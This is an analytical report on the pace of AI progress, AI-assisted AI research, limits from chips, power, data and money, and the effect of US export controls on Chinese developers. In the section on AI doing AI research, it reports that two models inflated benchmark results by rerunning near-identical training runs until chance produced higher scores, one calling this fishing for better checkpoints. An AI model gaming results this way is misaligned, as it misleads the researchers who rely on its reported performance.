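Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In his August 2025 post, Greenblatt recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by then. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. He later underestimated the pace. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to make AI research only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic is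 about 2 times.

How accurate a forecast looks can also depend on the measure. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Mowshowitz considers the speed-up at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. It finds that the scenario overstates the length of task that models complete 80% of the time by a factor of more than 100. Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on tests, but the more ambitious ones have overestimated how well models would do in ordinary work.

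### AI that does AI research

The main argument for further acceleration is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly loose instruction, handled a smaller OpenAI model's post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behaviour and skills. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

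Developers have an interest in such claims, so outside evidence is more valuable. The most important so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

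Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The published part relies heavily on a chart of model scores. Another blogger, dprkay (2026), redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump could come from a bigger model and need not recur. Even on this reading, there is some lasting acceleration, but less than a doubling.

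METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some independent support. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic released the two models only four months apart. But this was a pilot with one task, which had a clear numerical goal of the kind that suits AI.

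Models do much worse when they have to find the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better post-training method. Their results were compared with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if one generously ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

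Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have to check all such work, which reduces the benefit of automating it. Newer models that already knew the human method also fell short, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those from a year earlier.

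Other tests had similar results. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had several models do research without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, though the better models chose and ran their experiments more carefully. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

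These failures are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, because a company can work much faster if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people choose the questions and check the answers. The failures are evidence against the stronger claim that AI can already do the research alone. The speed-up will probably grow as models take over more of the engineering, but it can't grow without limit while the research still depends on human judgement.

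Even a limited speed-up could widen the gap between countries if it mainly benefits developers with the best models and enough chips to run many copies of them. The follower in the earlier example is 7 points, or six months, behind a frontier rising 14 points a year. If the frontier doubles its pace and the follower stays at 14, the follower will be 21 points, or nine months, behind after a year. If both doubled their pace, the gap would stay at 7 points and the lag would shrink to three months.

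### The remaining case for a plateau

The best argument for a coming plateau is that reasoning models brought a one-off gain. Developers began with very little reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind these models, and could increase it much faster than their total computing power. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of that computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total. The usual reply is that a new technique has arrived each time an old one slowed down. That was true over the past decade, but it took luck and effort and may not continue, and Ge and colleagues are right that extrapolating the trend means betting on more breakthroughs. The evidence against the argument is mostly about timing, since the frontier is above its trend two years after the first reasoning models.

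A second argument is that progress will stay confined to work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to get in coding and mathematics but hard to get for choosing a research direction. The flat trend on WeirdML and the poor results on METR's judgement tasks fit this view. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, although from a lower level. Checkable work is also a large part of AI research, so progress on it could speed up the search for methods that work on other tasks.

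The gap between tests and ordinary work gives sceptics more evidence. Naam calculates that the task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's staff can give the same models with 80% success, and 41 times as long for Google's staff. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on its own work, such as drafting short research articles. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

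A model can be bad at something and still be improving quickly, so low performance doesn't imply a plateau. Naam's more relevant finding is that horizons inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends imply. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend. If more companies published such figures and horizons kept growing slowly, the case for a plateau in useful capability would become much stronger, even with benchmark scores still rising.

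*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has units that, like degrees of temperature, always represent the same amount of change. A small step on a test could be a large step in capability, or the reverse. If so, the charts can show that one model is better than another, but they can't establish that progress is exponential, accelerating or levelling off. This matters less for a question such as how many months a follower lags, which depends only on the order in which models reached each level.

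The last argument is that progress depends on inputs that can't keep growing at their recent pace, above all computing power, money and data. AI systems that do research might not help much if each of their ideas needs an expensive experiment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings refute the strongest version of this argument, because Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of compute. He still thinks compute could plausibly become the bottleneck later, as AI supplies more of the research labour.

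## What could limit the growth of computing power, data and investment

Most forecasts of an AI slowdown begin with a slowdown in AI's inputs. According to Hobbs and colleagues, most progress in generative AI between 2012 and 2023 came from larger models, more training data and more compute. Researchers found that models improve fairly predictably as these inputs grow, in relationships they call scaling laws. These laws are only patterns in past data, but while they hold, a forecaster who can tell when chips, electricity or money will run short can also estimate when progress should slow.

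The compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Training data has grown by a factor of 2.6 a year, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) by 2.4, and the power used for training by 2.3. The compute for a frontier model became 2.8 times as expensive each year between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, a developer who spent $100 million on one model would spend $17 billion on one five years later and about $3 trillion after ten. Spending therefore can't keep growing at its past pace, and neither can compute unless chips become cheaper much faster than they have. Electricity and human-written text are also finite. Developers can add parameters as long as they have the compute and data to train them, so parameters aren't a separate limit.

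Some of the growth in compute came from changes that developers can make only once. Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scale-up since 2018 to this. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the largest will reach that length around 2027. Chips have also become faster by calculating with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of more precise 32-bit ones. There is little or no room to reduce precision further, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

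### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how long a compute slowdown would delay AI. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, *AC*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. In the second, efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute *E*:

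$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent *λ* is the return on experimental compute, and a higher *β* means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If compute grows steadily, efficiency settles at *λ/β* times the growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that developers keep dividing compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. The growth rate of the time horizon, *g<sub>Y</sub>*, is then proportional to that of total research compute, *g<sub>R</sub>*:

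$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R$$

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Growth rates are logarithmic, so compute that doubles each year grows half as fast as compute that quadruples. If a developer's compute went from quadrupling each year to doubling, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would take 14 months to double.

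The formula works only if *γ* is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each family and benchmark, although the largest models gained somewhat less than the slope implied.

They then applied OpenAI's spending projection, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If a model must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the one-month mark comes seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If each increase in compute also brings a smaller gain than the last, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead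 of two.

Progress is already faster than this model predicts. In the model's data, OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would require compute to grow about tenfold a year, but it grew about fourfold a year through 2025. One likely reason for the difference is AI's own contribution to research, which the model leaves out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicted that compute limits would slow growth somewhat, and that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have.

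The 2033 date is therefore probably too late, but compute still matters, because AI systems that do research also need chips. Even when Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. By contrast, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that there is a good chance that AI systems improving their own algorithms could keep accelerating progress without additional hardware.

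### The 2024 estimate for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that would be possible by the end of the decade. It measured the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2×10²⁵ operations.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several US sites |
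| Chips | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) |
| Delays within the system | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² | Current networks, with calculations that have to happen in sequence |

The conclusion was that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible, with power the first constraint and chips the second. It did not cover whether anyone would pay for such a run.

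The headline figure of 2×10²⁹ operations has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest existing ones. The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Compute has to grow only about threefold a year from that level to reach the headline figure by the end of 2030. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so larger runs may already have taken place. The individual limits have changed more since 2024. Power now looks less restrictive than it did, while memory and money look more so.

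### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a package that connects them closely. A shortage of any one part holds up production of the whole chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the main bottleneck and will probably remain scarce through 2027.

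Packaging has also become scarce again. In July 2026 the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages most AI chips, told investors that packaging capacity was still very short (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September TSMC was also short of its most advanced logic capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They can therefore get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but they have to wait for new capacity to get more packaging and memory.

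*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites industry talk that monthly packaging output will rise to almost three times its late-2025 level. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023 in the surge that followed ChatGPT's release.

The leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply has grown, which they can do only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the leading developers' combined share at 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they will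 hold about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5 times a year, they will reach that share in three years. After that, they can add compute only about as fast as factories can make chips.

AI companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, and the capacity to produce it 3.4-fold. A later estimate for agents' work put capacity growth at 4.6-fold, still much slower than demand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours and OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora. Serving customers leaves fewer chips for research in the short run, but their payments help buy more.

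### Electric power and local opposition

In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts of power by 2030. Epoch AI has since judged more than 50 gigawatts plausible there and more than 100 worldwide. A training run of 2×10²⁹ operations would need about 6 gigawatts. That is about half a percent of American generating capacity, but more than the 5 gigawatts that supplied Northern Virginia's nearly 300 data centres in 2024, so the main difficulty is getting enough power to one place. Developers can divide a run among several sites, and with three to five years' notice they can have new gas or solar plants built. So far, limits on power haven't stopped individual sites from growing. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

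Neighbours and other users of the grid can delay projects. Hobbs and colleagues mention a data centre in Chile that had to wait until its developer dealt with concerns about water. In Pennsylvania, two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs. New designs that need no fresh water may resolve concerns like those in Chile. A refusal in one town mostly just delays a developer, because it can build elsewhere. Opposition would limit total computing power only if it spread to most of the places with enough electricity.

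### Data

If training data keeps growing 2.6 times a year, it will be almost 120 times as large in five years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and that this amount would grow by only half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable supply. Developers will therefore rely increasingly on synthetic data, which models produce, and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

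For this reason, *AI in 2030* argues that the shortage can be overcome. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, is more pessimistic and predicts that human-written text will run out around 2029. The two agree about human-written text and differ mainly on how well models can learn from substitutes. So far the substitutes have worked best in mathematics and coding.

### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking over other companies' chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require this spending to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The companies building data centres are already stretching their finances.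 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that investment by five large technology companies was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory four to five. Investors will probably want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

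That slowdown hasn't started. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the estimate, and its spending has since been growing threefold a year. Revenue growth helps explain why investors haven't waited. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding can't sustain the pace, and repeating this decade's scale-up would take until about 2050.

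Even then, compute would keep growing for some years. Companies that spent the same amount each year would still add chips, and each generation would be better than the last. A shortage of money is the most likely cause of slower compute growth around the end of the decade, and it could happen without any conflict between countries.

### Reasoning training and the compute ceiling

Reasoning training may have brought a one-off gain, and compute figures give a rough date for when that gain will end. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1 had four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argued in May 2025 that this growth rate couldn't last. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model about as good as o1, had used roughly 6×10²³ operations for reasoning training, and the largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10²⁶. If compute for reasoning training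 kept growing tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about nine months, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.

Epoch AI expected the computing power used for reasoning training to catch up with the total used for training by 2026, after which it could grow only as fast as the total. Progress in capability hasn't slowed since, but developers don't publish how much computing power they use for reasoning training, so outsiders can't tell whether it has caught up. If it has, larger models, better methods and AI's help with research have made up for the slower growth. Epoch AI allowed for this, noting that better data and algorithms might account for most of the gains.

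### Where the supply chain could break

Developers outside China depend on a few suppliers. They need TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, as well as SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, which together make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

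Without TSMC or the Korean memory makers, the supply of new AI chips would shrink within months. Losing access to new ASML machines would affect supply more slowly, because existing factories would keep running but could hardly expand.

Chinese rare earths are further back in the chip supply chain. China refines around 90% of the world's supply, and the chip industry uses small amounts in precision motors and polishing materials. The controls that China suspended in November 2025 would have required case-by-case licences for uses in advanced chips. An embargo would probably hurt equipment makers first, and stockpiles would soften the effect because the quantities are small. The effect would be closer to losing access to new chipmaking machines than to losing Taiwan's chip production.

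The table roughly illustrates the difference, with the world's AI compute set at 100 when the disruption begins. It assumes that compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, so the previous year added 60 of the 100. It also assumes that during a blockade of Taiwan, factories elsewhere supply a tenth of that amount.

| Case | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 250 | 625 |
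| No new chipmaking machines, so output stays at last year's level | 160 | 220 |
| One-year blockade of Taiwan, after which production resumes its earlier growth | 106 | 256 |
| Permanent loss of Taiwan's factories, without replacement | 106 | 112 |

A one-year blockade of Taiwan that left the chip factories intact would delay compute by about a year. Losing the factories permanently would nearly stop compute growth until others replaced them. New factories take four to five years to build, but existing ones outside TSMC could switch from phone chips to AI chips sooner. They make about a tenth of the world's advanced logic, not far below the share that went into AI chips in 2025. Designers would first have to adapt their chips to another manufacturer's process, and someone would have to replace TSMC's packaging. Even without new chips, the five leading AI developers could roughly double their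 compute by outbidding everyone else, since they used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

How much capability growth would slow depends on whether algorithms can improve without more chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. If that continued through the first year after a permanent loss of chip supply, effective compute would still nearly triple, compared with a sevenfold rise in a normal year. In Whitfill and colleagues' basic model, efficiency gains depend on experiments continuing to grow, so growth in the time horizon would eventually fall to about 6% of its earlier rate, close to a plateau. The actual slowdown would probably fall between these two cases, since researchers could still experiment on all their existing chips.

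### A delay for one country or a plateau for all

Export controls have so far changed who gets scarce components more than how many the world makes. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers. New US controls then closed that market, and by the second half of 2025 the four American chip designers were using nearly all of the world's supply. Their demand was already rising, but the controls removed a large rival buyer. The world's computing power has kept growing quickly through four years of restrictions, which is consistent with controls delaying the country they target without slowing the frontier, or even helping it a little.

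A worldwide plateau would require the loss of suppliers that all the leading developers share, and only the loss of Taiwan's chip factories would be large enough to cause one quickly. That loss would hurt the United States more than China in one respect, because Huawei already makes its AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues that export controls may make such a loss more likely, because China has less reason to protect Taiwan's factories if it can't buy their best chips, and it might gain by cutting off American access. This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it. CFG also cites forecasters who put the chance of a Chinese invasion before 2035 at 30%, but an invasion could have many causes besides chips.

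The same rivalry is pushing production out of Taiwan. TSMC has raised its planned investment in the United States to $165 billion. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* says this reduces the concentration of production in Taiwan but does not eliminate it. TSMC intends to make 30% of its most advanced chips in Arizona. If it made and packaged them there, the world's compute would grow by about 22% in the first year of a blockade, instead of 6%.

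## How losing access to chips slows an AI developer

A developer that can't buy the best AI chips can buy weaker ones, rent the best ones in another country, or make do with those it owns. It usually ends up with less compute than it would have had, and its next model comes later or is less capable.

### From fewer chips to a later model

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and a developer's chips can supply them only at a certain rate:

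operations in a training run = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

A developer that loses half its chips can either use half as much compute for a training run or train for twice as long. Training for longer makes economic sense only up to a total of about nine months.

Weaker chips cause the same loss and some extra ones. The developer needs more of them, so breakdowns are more frequent, and the chips have to exchange more data during training, so each spends more time waiting. Some weaker chips are still good at one part of the work. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, does arithmetic at only about 15% of the speed of the company's H100 but reads memory somewhat faster. This makes it poor for training, which mostly needs arithmetic, and quite good for inference, which means running a finished model.

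AI developers use the same chips to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. A company short of chips can postpone experiments more easily than it can turn customers away, but it then finds fewer improvements to its methods, and its algorithmic efficiency grows more slowly. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers.

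Turning customers away also leaves less money for new chips. Large companies can cover the shortfall for a while. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, had 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt in June 2026 and 13.7 billion more debt than cash in September. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese commentator's notes on the company's earnings call, attributes most of the change to advance payments for computing power. A start-up can't borrow on that scale, so a shortage of chips to serve its customers soon limits its research as well.

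These effects take time to appear. A model released this month was trained on chips that its developer bought or rented many months ago, and it builds on experiments from before that. Comparing models soon after a restriction will therefore miss most of the restriction's effect.

### How much delay a shortage of compute causes

A simple formula converts a shortage of compute into a lag. Let *R* be the leader's advantage in effective compute, so that *R* = 10 means that the leader has ten times as much as the follower. Let *G* be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. The leader was at the follower's present level *L* years ago, and has since grown by a factor of *G<sup>L</sup>*, which must equal *R*. Taking logarithms gives

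$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

If physical compute quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency triples, *G* is 12. A tenfold advantage then gives a lag of 2.30/2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

Because of the logarithms, even a large advantage in compute gives only a moderate lag. With *G* = 12, halving the follower's compute adds a little over three months, whether the leader's advantage was threefold or thirtyfold before. If both sides then grow at the same rate, the lag stays at its new length. Controls lengthen it year after year only if they keep the follower growing more slowly than the leader. If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of *H* a year, each year adds

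$$1 - \frac{\ln H}{\ln G}$$

years to the lag. The table applies this to a leader with *G* = 12. In the middle column, the follower's algorithms keep improving as fast as before. In the last column, their improvement slows in proportion to the growth of compute, as it eventually does in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

| Follower's physical compute | Added lag per year, if efficiency keeps tripling | Added lag per year, if efficiency slows in proportion |
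|---|---|---|
| Quadruples each year | None | None |
| Doubles each year | 3.3 months | 6 months |
| Stays the same | 6.7 months | 12 months |

How much controls delay a developer therefore depends heavily on whether it can keep finding better methods with fewer chips. A follower that gets no new chips falls about seven months further behind each year if it can still improve its methods, but makes no progress if it can't.

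The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, in the same way for both sides, and that the leader grew at a steady rate throughout the lag. If *G* is 4 instead of 12, a tenfold advantage corresponds to 20 months instead of 11, so an error in the growth rate matters as much as an error in the advantage. The formula also leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader, for example through distillation.

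The advantage *R* is also hard to measure. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg broadcast, cites a researcher who put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 70% and China's at 10%. If both countries had equally efficient methods, a sevenfold advantage would give a lag of about nine months. But no developer can use all of its country's chips, and the Chinese figure leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The formula is more reliable for estimating how much a given restriction would change the lag than for estimating the lag itself.

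### What China can make for itself

A Chinese developer that loses all foreign supply can still get chips made in China. The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend line, which is manufactured by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC prints its finest circuits with older machines. These have to expose some layers of the chip several times, and each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error.

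These errors lower the yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the yield for Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40% from about 20% a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. Raising the yield from 40% to 60% would give Huawei 50% more usable chips from the same factory.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The market researcher IDC put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 AI chips, according to a 2026 Reuters report. Huawei's stock of foreign-made parts probably explains much of the difference. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million processor dies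 made by TSMC before the supply was cut off, and was still turning them into finished chips. Kessler's figure is therefore probably the better guide to what China could make without foreign parts in 2025, and IDC's to what its developers could buy.

Memory may limit Chinese AI chip production more than processors do. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei relied on a stockpile of foreign-made stacks. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of these chips. That forecast is more than a year old, so actual output may differ.

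Huawei's 910C chip is about three-quarters as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and a third as fast as the later B200. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, multiplied chip speed by output to estimate that Huawei would produce 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In this forecast, Huawei's production rises, but the percentage falls because Nvidia's chips improve faster. McGuire supports the export controls, and his forecast leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but it relies partly on Huawei's own published plans.

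The researcher cited by EconoTimes estimated that Chinese chips, legally imported foreign chips, and foreign chips imported in breach of the controls each provide roughly a third of the computing power inside China. This implies that about two-thirds of the capacity is still foreign, though the estimate is uncertain, especially for smuggling. Sales figures make China look more self-sufficient. According to IDC, Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025. But that share doesn't account for differences in chip speed, and the stock of chips changes more slowly than sales.

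The dependence is greatest in training. In August 2025 the Financial Times, again citing anonymous sources, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had persistent technical problems. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. According to EconoTimes, DeepSeek has since used Huawei chips for some training too. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said in the same broadcast that Chinese chips could handle some inference but that training frontier models required the most advanced processors.

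### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

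In January 2026 Washington was loosening its controls on chip exports. Licence terms published in the Federal Register allowed sales to China of up to half as many of a given chip as US customers received, provided that buyers prevented unauthorised remote use. The political mood changed in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) connects the new rule to the scandal. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule.

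The central provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide on applications case by case. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it receives its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence.

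Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. This equals about 750 H100 chips or 330 B200s, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s could do about 2×10²⁴ operations in three months. That is a tenth of what GPT-4 probably needed in 2022 and about a two-hundredth of the largest publicly known training run.

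The threshold therefore allows small experiments and modest services, but not training a frontier model. A developer can't easily get around it by splitting a training run across several sites, because the run would need a network that lets the sites share work as a single system, and BIS counts data centres linked in this way together.

The whole rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have a 90-day grace period. If they want to continue, they must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Press accounts disagree about when the rule applies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), for example, reported that it would take effect in 90 days.

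Some companies may drop their Chinese customers sooner than they have to. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also includes claims about whether past arrangements were legal, which the firm considers contestable. A data centre operator that fears an investigation, or that needs more American chips next year, has good reason to act early.

Several other provisions affect the supply of compute:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if suppliers report the shipments.
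- Chip designers based in China have fewer ways to get a foreign factory to make advanced processors for them, which makes it harder to build up another stock like Huawei's.
- Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the limit on rented compute, so online shops and social networks can keep using foreign data centres for this purpose.

The rule could still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to visit the United States in December. The rule's effect will also depend on how many licences officials grant.

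### Reported delays

Tencent gave the clearest on-the-record statement, on its 18 November earnings call. Its president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said the next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, 2026). Lau said the rule set everyone in China back. He saw constraints on both the computing power Tencent builds and what it rents (钛媒体, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*, 2026).

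Tencent had been releasing versions of its Hunyuan model about every two months. It released a preview of Hy3 at the end of April, the full version in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the full Hy4 on 4 November. 卫夕指北 writes that investors expected Hy5 around the turn of the year, so a delay should soon be visible. Tencent is also withdrawing from some prepaid contracts for computing power.

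James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company could now run inference very effectively on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips. The rule has not yet affected Tencent's income from inference and cloud services, and cloud revenue was 35% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. The shortage therefore affects Tencent's training directly, but so far not by reducing its revenue.

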